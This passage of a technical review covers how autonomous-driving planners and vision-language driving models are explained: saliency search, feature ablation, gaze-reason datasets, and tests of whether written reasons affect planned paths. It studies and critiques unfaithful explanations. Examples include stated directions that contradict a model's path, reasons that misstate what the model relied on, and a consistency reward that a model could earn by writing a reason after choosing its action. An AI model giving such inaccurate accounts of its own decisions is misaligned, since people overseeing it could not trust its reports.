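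Let V be all the regions, S a selected set and ŷ the path that the planner produces from the full images. ŷ(S) is the path it produces when it receives only the regions in S, with a fixed baseline value everywhere else. The sufficiency score is

F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two paths. A score of 0 means that the selected regions alone reproduce the original path. The necessity score is

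F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

where V∖S means all the regions except those in S. A high score means that the path changes a lot when the selected regions are gone. The method adds the two scores, each multiplied by a chosen weight.

Using both tests helps with joint causes. Suppose two pedestrians are each enough to stop the car, and the path changes by 6 units if the planner drives on instead. With both weights set to 1, the scores are:

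| Selected regions | Sufficiency | Necessity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| One pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pedestrians | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each pedestrian raises the total by 6, so they get equal credit, although removing either one alone has no effect.

The example assumes that the planner would keep driving if its camera images were blank. If blank images make it stop, selecting no regions already gives a sufficiency score of 0. The first pedestrian then adds nothing, and the second gets all the credit. This is a concern because testing whether a few regions are sufficient means blanking out nearly everything else in six images, which takes the planner even further from its training data than masking one pedestrian does.

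Trying every set of regions would take far too long, so the method builds the set step by step, always adding whatever raises the total most. It ranks groups of neighbouring regions first and then the regions within each group. A region's value on the finished map is how much it raised the total.

### Predicting a collision from the map

Yang, Liu and colleagues then asked whether the shape of a map reveals that a plan is dangerous. They reduced each map to three numbers:

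- entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the map, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the total;
- the spread of the highlighted pixels around their centre within each camera image;
- the Gini coefficient across cameras, a measure of inequality that is high when one or two cameras dominate.

The researchers thought that a planner is easily disrupted if it relies on a small area or a single camera. A plan counted as a collision if the car's outline overlapped a recorded obstacle at any point along the planned path. These were not actual crashes, because the drives were recorded and no car followed the plans.

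The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for telling colliding plans from safe ones, where chance is 0.5. The scene-layout controls are the number of visible objects, how spread out they are and how unevenly they are divided among the cameras.

| Predictors | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three scene-layout controls | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ten wider scene controls | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
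| Three map statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |

The map statistics did about as well on scenes that were not used to fit the prediction. They evidently contain information about risk that a count of nearby objects does not. Their lead is smaller against the ten wider controls, which include the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres. For BridgeAD and UniAD, the lead is only 0.07 and 0.08. The 0.477 for GenAD is strange, since the car's speed alone scored 0.648 for that planner.

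None of this identifies the object responsible, because the three statistics discard the location of the highlighted pixels. If someone moved a hot spot from a pedestrian to an equally large billboard in the same image, the entropy, spread and balance between cameras would stay much the same, and so would the predicted risk.

A more basic reason is that the map explains the planned path, and a planner may hit an object precisely because that object had no influence on the path. If the planner ignores a pedestrian and plans a path straight through them, a faithful map gives the pedestrian a low score. An investigator who took the highest-scoring region as the cause of the predicted collision would blame something else. Yang, Liu and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of safety, and describe their link with risk as a statistical pattern that guarantees nothing about a single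 case.

### Changing features inside the network

Researchers can also change the planner's internal numbers instead of the images. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) does this with GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and chooses the best. GTRS computes separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface, obeying traffic lights and making progress, among other criteria.

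A single number inside a network often combines information about several unrelated things. To separate them, Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that approximates the planner's internal state x as Dz. Here z is a list of 256 features, at most 64 of them active at once, and each column of D is the pattern that one feature stands for. They looked up the scenes that activate each feature most. Some features respond to a car ahead, and one responds to yellow road markings at left turns.

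One experiment measured a feature's influence on one of the planner's scores by replacing the feature with its average value and recording how much the score changed. One "car ahead" feature affected the score for obeying traffic lights. The planner had apparently learned to use the car as a clue to the light, because a car close in front often means that a junction or red light is nearby. The feature's effect on the score is causal, even though the planner learned it from a correlation in the data.

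Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influential.

| Measure (higher is better) | All features | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
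| Staying on the drivable surface | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered the score before any features were changed, so the gain over the original planner is about 0.07, not 0.10. The altered planner also makes less progress, and a more cautious car will tend to have fewer collisions whatever the three features represent. Setting three other influential features to zero would show whether the choice of features mattered.

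The experiment is also incomplete as an explanation. It shows that the three features affect the driving, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't identify what the features respond to on the road. An engineer learns that the planner drives better without them, but not which object or situation was causing the trouble.

Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the way a feature in their own planner responds to a change in the scene matches its effect on braking. They measured how strongly each feature responded when they added a pedestrian, added a stop sign or turned a light red. Separately, they increased the feature by hand and measured the effect on braking. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, and the correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. They correctly describe the agreement as consistently positive, but it is too weak for a feature's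 response to pedestrians to reliably indicate whether it makes the car brake.

Measuring at only one point inside the network may also miss some of an object's influence. Panda and colleagues measured how much removing each object changed Alpamayo 1's internal state at the point where the language part of the model hands over to the part that draws the path. In about 17% of removals, this change was below the median but the effect on the path's accuracy was above the median.

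### Before a crash or afterwards

In DADA-2000, the visible warning before a crash lasts less than two seconds on average, so an explanation meant to help before the crash has to be ready within that time.

Yang, Liu and colleagues' search takes 174 seconds per moment of driving for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270, or about 21 minutes, for UniAD. A more exhaustive search they compared it with was more faithful on most measures but took from 11 minutes to an hour and three quarters. They accept that their method can't yet monitor risk in real time.

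Filling in the background is also done afterwards. It takes at least one generated image and one run of the model per object, and more if the model receives several frames or camera views. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 masks for the 157 objects they removed for one model, and people reviewed and corrected the masks by hand. Plain masking skips the image generation, so it requires little beyond the extra runs of the model.

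Deleting objects one at a time from the planner's input list is the best candidate for use on the road. If the planner takes 20 milliseconds per run, testing 15 objects takes 0.3 seconds, or less if the runs happen in parallel. But this only works for planners that receive such a list, and it misses effects that appear only when two or more objects are deleted together. Testing all 105 pairs in sequence would take another 2.1 seconds.

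Setting a feature to zero adds almost no computing time once the autoencoder is trained and the feature is chosen, so a car could drive with the change permanently in place. But this would alter how the car drives in every scene, and it would not explain why the car braked in a particular one.

Investigators are under much less time pressure after a crash, so they could combine several methods. They would need the exact camera frames, the speed history, the route and the version of the model that was running. If the model samples its paths at random, they would also need the random seed, or enough repeated runs to separate the effect of removing an object from chance.

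## Do written reasons make an attention map a better explanation?

An attention map that highlights a pedestrian doesn't show why that area drew attention. The pedestrian might be about to cross, or might be standing in front of a traffic light that the driver was checking. A written reason can distinguish these cases, and it can also be tested. If a car slowed "for the pedestrian", it should not have slowed if the pedestrian had not been there.

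*Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the task of explaining driver attention into where people look, what they look at, and why. The paper introduces W3DA, the benchmark that several gaze predictors in earlier sections used, and LLada, a model that outputs all three.

### How W3DA got its reasons

W3DA contains 69,980 frames from 3,548 videos, divided about equally between normal driving, critical situations and crashes. The gaze maps come from four older datasets, none of which included reasons. Zhou and colleagues kept a frame only if the scene or the gaze had changed markedly since the last one they kept, to avoid labelling thousands of near-identical frames.

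They gave each frame to Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model that processes images and text, with the gaze map laid over it as a grey mask. They told the model to imagine that it was driving, count the regions of attention, name them, and give a reason for each that began with "To". The prompt also described the situation. For normal and critical driving, the description included the speed, the right of way and the car's current action, such as slowing down. For frames just before a crash, it included the type of accident and its cause.

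Human experts then corrected the drafts. They removed objects that weren't in the picture, added important ones the model had missed, and rewrote reasons that didn't fit the scene. They also adjusted reasons to agree with traffic law and ordinary driving intuition.

### How LLada works

LLada receives the frame and a written description of the situation, but no gaze map. It works in three steps:

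1. A pretrained image network turns the frame into visual features.
2. A language model, Vicuna-7B, combines these features with the description. It writes what people would look at and why.
3. The language model's output also contains a special attention marker. A decoder combines the model's internal state at that marker with the visual features and draws the gaze map.

Training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

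L = 2L_map + L_text

Here L_map measures how far the predicted map is from the recorded one, and L_text measures how badly the model predicts each next word of the reference text. Neither term compares the map with the text. LLada could therefore highlight a van and write about a cyclist, and the formula would penalise only the differences from the references.

Still, each task seems to improve results on the other. The text got worse when Zhou and colleagues left out the map, and the maps improved when they added first the descriptions and then the reasons.

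The table shows LLada's results by type of scene. BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in a generated text also appear in the reference, and 1 is a perfect score. Most competitors first predict a gaze map and then use a second model to describe it.

| Scene | Correlation with human gaze | NSS | BLEU | Best competitor's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.583 | 5.376 | 0.436 | 0.307 |
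| Critical situations | 0.579 | 5.271 | 0.444 | 0.287 |
| Crashes | 0.396 | 3.216 | 0.376 | 0.270 |

LLada has a large lead in BLEU, but BLEU is a poor guide to whether a reason is right. Suppose the reference is "To assess the pedestrian's movement and speed and avoid a potential collision", and a model writes the same sentence with "cyclist's" in place of "pedestrian's". The model's sentence names the wrong road user, but it scores about 0.73 on the usual version of BLEU, which counts matching phrases of up to four words. That is far above LLada's average.

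### A pedestrian in front of the car

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian is in front of the car. LLada's map highlights the pedestrian, and its written reason is "assessing the pedestrian's movement and speed to avoid a potential collision". An older model, GazeXplain, misses the pedestrian and produces a reason that would fit almost any road.

LLada's answer is clearly better, and it might be enough for training new drivers. As an explanation of an action, though, it is a hypothesis. If the driver braked, the sentence suggests that the pedestrian was the cause, but the driver might have been braking for a red light anyway. If a planner braked in the same scene, LLada's sentence would explain its braking only if deleting the pedestrian changed the planned speed.

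### Whose reason is it?

The written reasons in W3DA are guesses about why people looked where they did, generated by Qwen-VL-Max and edited by experts who weren't present when the gaze was recorded. Nobody asked the people themselves. About two thirds of the frames come from BDD-A and DADA-2000, whose viewers were watching someone else's drive on a screen.

The editing rules make the written reasons a less accurate record of why viewers looked where they did. If a viewer looked at a cyclist because of a bright jacket, a reason edited to agree with traffic law and driving intuition will probably mention keeping a safe distance. That explains well why a careful driver should look at the cyclist. The crash prompts add hindsight, because Qwen-VL-Max was given the cause of the accident when it explained the gaze of people who didn't yet know an accident would happen.

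Ke and colleagues found a more basic problem in that some of the labels name objects nobody looked at. Qwen-VL-Max had the whole picture as well as the gaze map, so it could pick out a conspicuous car where nobody had looked. When Ke and colleagues rebuilt the labels, the average gaze intensity inside the labelled objects rose from 0.18 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase is automatic, because their procedure discards outlines that contain little gaze. Gaze data can show whether people looked at the labelled objects, but not whether the new reasons, which another language model wrote, are true.

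Some evidence suggests that language models are too quick to call things causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the objects in street scenes by their effect on the car with the camera. An active object affects the car's motion now, as a green light does when the car drives through it. A dormant object could soon affect it, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and a distractor has no plausible effect. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 scenes. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from a cause to a distractor. Chembu and colleagues note that their prompts may partly explain the errors, but Qwen-VL-Max is an older model that did a similar task, so it may have made the same mistake.

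Even so, the method is spreading. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025), GPT-4o drafts descriptions of gaze shifts in BDD-A, including why the next target may matter, and experts review them. It would be better to stop the video just after a gaze shift and ask the viewer why they looked there. Viewers have some evidence about their own reasons that the experts lack, though they aren't perfectly reliable.

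### Right action, right reason

Other models give reasons for a driving decision instead of for a gaze map, so researchers can score the decision and the reasons together. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) does this on BDD-OIA, a set of 22,835 dashcam frames. People labelled each frame with one or more of four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and with any of 21 reasons that applied, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian.

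Their joint F1 score gives credit for an action and reason only if both match the labels. The model scored 48.7%, against 46.2% for an earlier model called NLE-DM. The joint F1 is an average of the scores for each frame. If the labels give a traffic light and a pedestrian as reasons to stop, and the model outputs only "stop" and "traffic light", its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%, so the frame scores 67%. Hosseini Azad and colleagues describe the model as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.7% of cases, which is not quite accurate because a frame can get partial credit.

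When every type of action and reason counts equally, the scores fall to 36.8% and 31.9%, because the model is bad at rare reasons. Its F1 score on reasons is 0.80 for traffic lights but 0.11 for riders and 0 for a turning car in front.

The joint score improves on scoring actions and reasons separately because it is stricter, but it still measures agreement with human annotators. Suppose the model stops because the brake lights ahead are on, and its reason component outputs "traffic light" because there is a red light in the picture. The model gets full marks for that frame, but would lose them if it correctly reported its reliance on the brake lights. Some labels are also wrong. In one frame, annotators marked "turn right" as possible although snow, a pavement and a person were in the way, so the model lost credit for rejecting the turn.

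This model first computes a probability for each action, then passes these probabilities to the component that chooses the reasons. Hosseini Azad and colleagues argue that a system needs the decision before it can explain it. That is sensible, but it means that the chosen reasons come after the decision and cannot affect it. When they trained a version without reasons, its F1 for actions was 0.713, compared with 0.710 for the full model.

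Some of the reasons can apparently be guessed from the action. A version trained only to give reasons scored 0.542 when it received predicted actions and 0.607 when it received the correct ones. If the correct action is "stop", "traffic light" is a good guess at the reason, even when the light had nothing to do with the model's own decision.

The accompanying heat maps don't show whether the stated reason affected the action. Hosseini Azad and colleagues compute Grad-CAM from an equal mixture of the action and reason scores, so a pedestrian can be highlighted for raising the score for the reason "pedestrian" even if they had no effect on the score for "stop". Testing this would require removing the pedestrian and checking both scores separately.

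### General models can predict gaze too

Large models that process images and text have learned a lot about how people behave, so they may predict gaze without special training. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on 1,423 driving frames.

| Model | Correlation with human gaze | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
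| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.868 | 0.314 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.772 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4o | 0.673 | 0.506 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.427 | 2.932 |

Except for InternVL3-9B, these models' scores look much better than LLada's, but their task was much easier. The models received the gaze maps of the five previous frames and had to predict the next map. Wu and colleagues built each reference map from the gaze of six consecutive frames, so neighbouring maps probably share most of their gaze points. Repeating the previous map might well have scored as highly as any of these models. All of the models are now old.

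Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a harder test, without giving the models any gaze data. Two open models listed the places they would examine in 4,887 photographs of everyday scenes, either to find an object or to remember the scene. When the object was present, the search maps of one model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, had a correlation of 0.73 with the maps of people searching for the same object and 0.15 with the maps of people memorising the scene. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model can predict where people would look for something that isn't there.

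That is impressive, although still photographs are very different from video of a car swerving across a junction. Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights, and these matched human gaze less well than the places the models listed. Such a model is therefore a good source of plausible maps and sentences, but its output is poor evidence of what any planner focuses on, even a planner built from the same model.

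### When the cited object disappears

Some driving models write a reason and then output a path, so researchers can check whether the two match. In a removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model had named in its reason and ran the model again. In the cases they evaluated, the new text never treated the missing object as still there, which at first seems to support written reasons.

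This shows that the text depends on the image. An ordinary captioning system would pass the same test, since it too would stop mentioning a truck that had been removed from the picture. The written reason explains the driving only if the path changes as well, and it didn't always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA, gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason to move slightly right. When the truck was removed, the model wrote that it would move left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

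The test also covers only objects that a model mentions. If a model mentions the truck but responds to a traffic cone, the test won't include removing the cone. To check for omissions, researchers would have to remove objects that the model doesn't mention.

### Changing the reason and keeping the scene

Manalu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the images the same, edited the model's written reason and had the model compute the path again. Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. The table gives the average change in the path in metres. For scale, the last column gives the change when the camera images are blank.

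| Model | Reason deleted | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| ORION (different dataset) | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Deleting the reason may disturb them simply because they always had one in training, much as a black rectangle disturbs a model trained only on real roads. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning. Rewriting the decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of many lanes. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even this change had only a fifth of the effect of blank cameras, but blank cameras are an extreme comparison.

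They then compared each model's stated direction with its unedited path. On the same dataset, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, which is no better than a coin toss. Some of those mismatches may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. If a model says it will go left, and its path moves left around a parked van and then follows a bend to the right, the measure would count that as a contradiction.

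The two tests show that AutoVLA's reasons usually agree with its path but barely affect it. Putting in a decision from another scene moves the path only 11 centimetres more than a paraphrase does. The text and the path probably both follow from the images and the route. A joint score like the one on BDD-OIA would reward AutoVLA for this agreement but would not show how little the path depends on the reason.

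### Other tests, and training for consistency

An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion by training models with different information. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation data lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. This shows that a planner can do without written reasons, but a planner that has them might still use them, so editing a trained model's written reasoning is the better test.

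Chembu and colleagues also tried such edits, but on a single scene. When they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for conflicting behaviour, its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues' much larger test found an effect on average, so the text may not have mattered in this scene.

The main experiment compares 13 models on questions about causes and on the accuracy of their paths. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and path error was only −0.1, a rough estimate given that there were only 13 models. The answers were also scored against what affected the recorded car, so a model that responded to a parked car and reported it would be marked wrong if the parked car had not affected the recorded car.

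*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to fix the problem in training. It uses a second model, Pinocchio, to detect contradictions between the scene, the written reasoning and the action, and rewards the driving model for avoiding them. This made the reasoning more consistent and the driving more robust in unfamiliar situations. But a model could earn the reward by choosing its action first and then writing a reason to suit it. To rule that out, researchers would have to remove the object named in the reason and check that the car no longer brakes.
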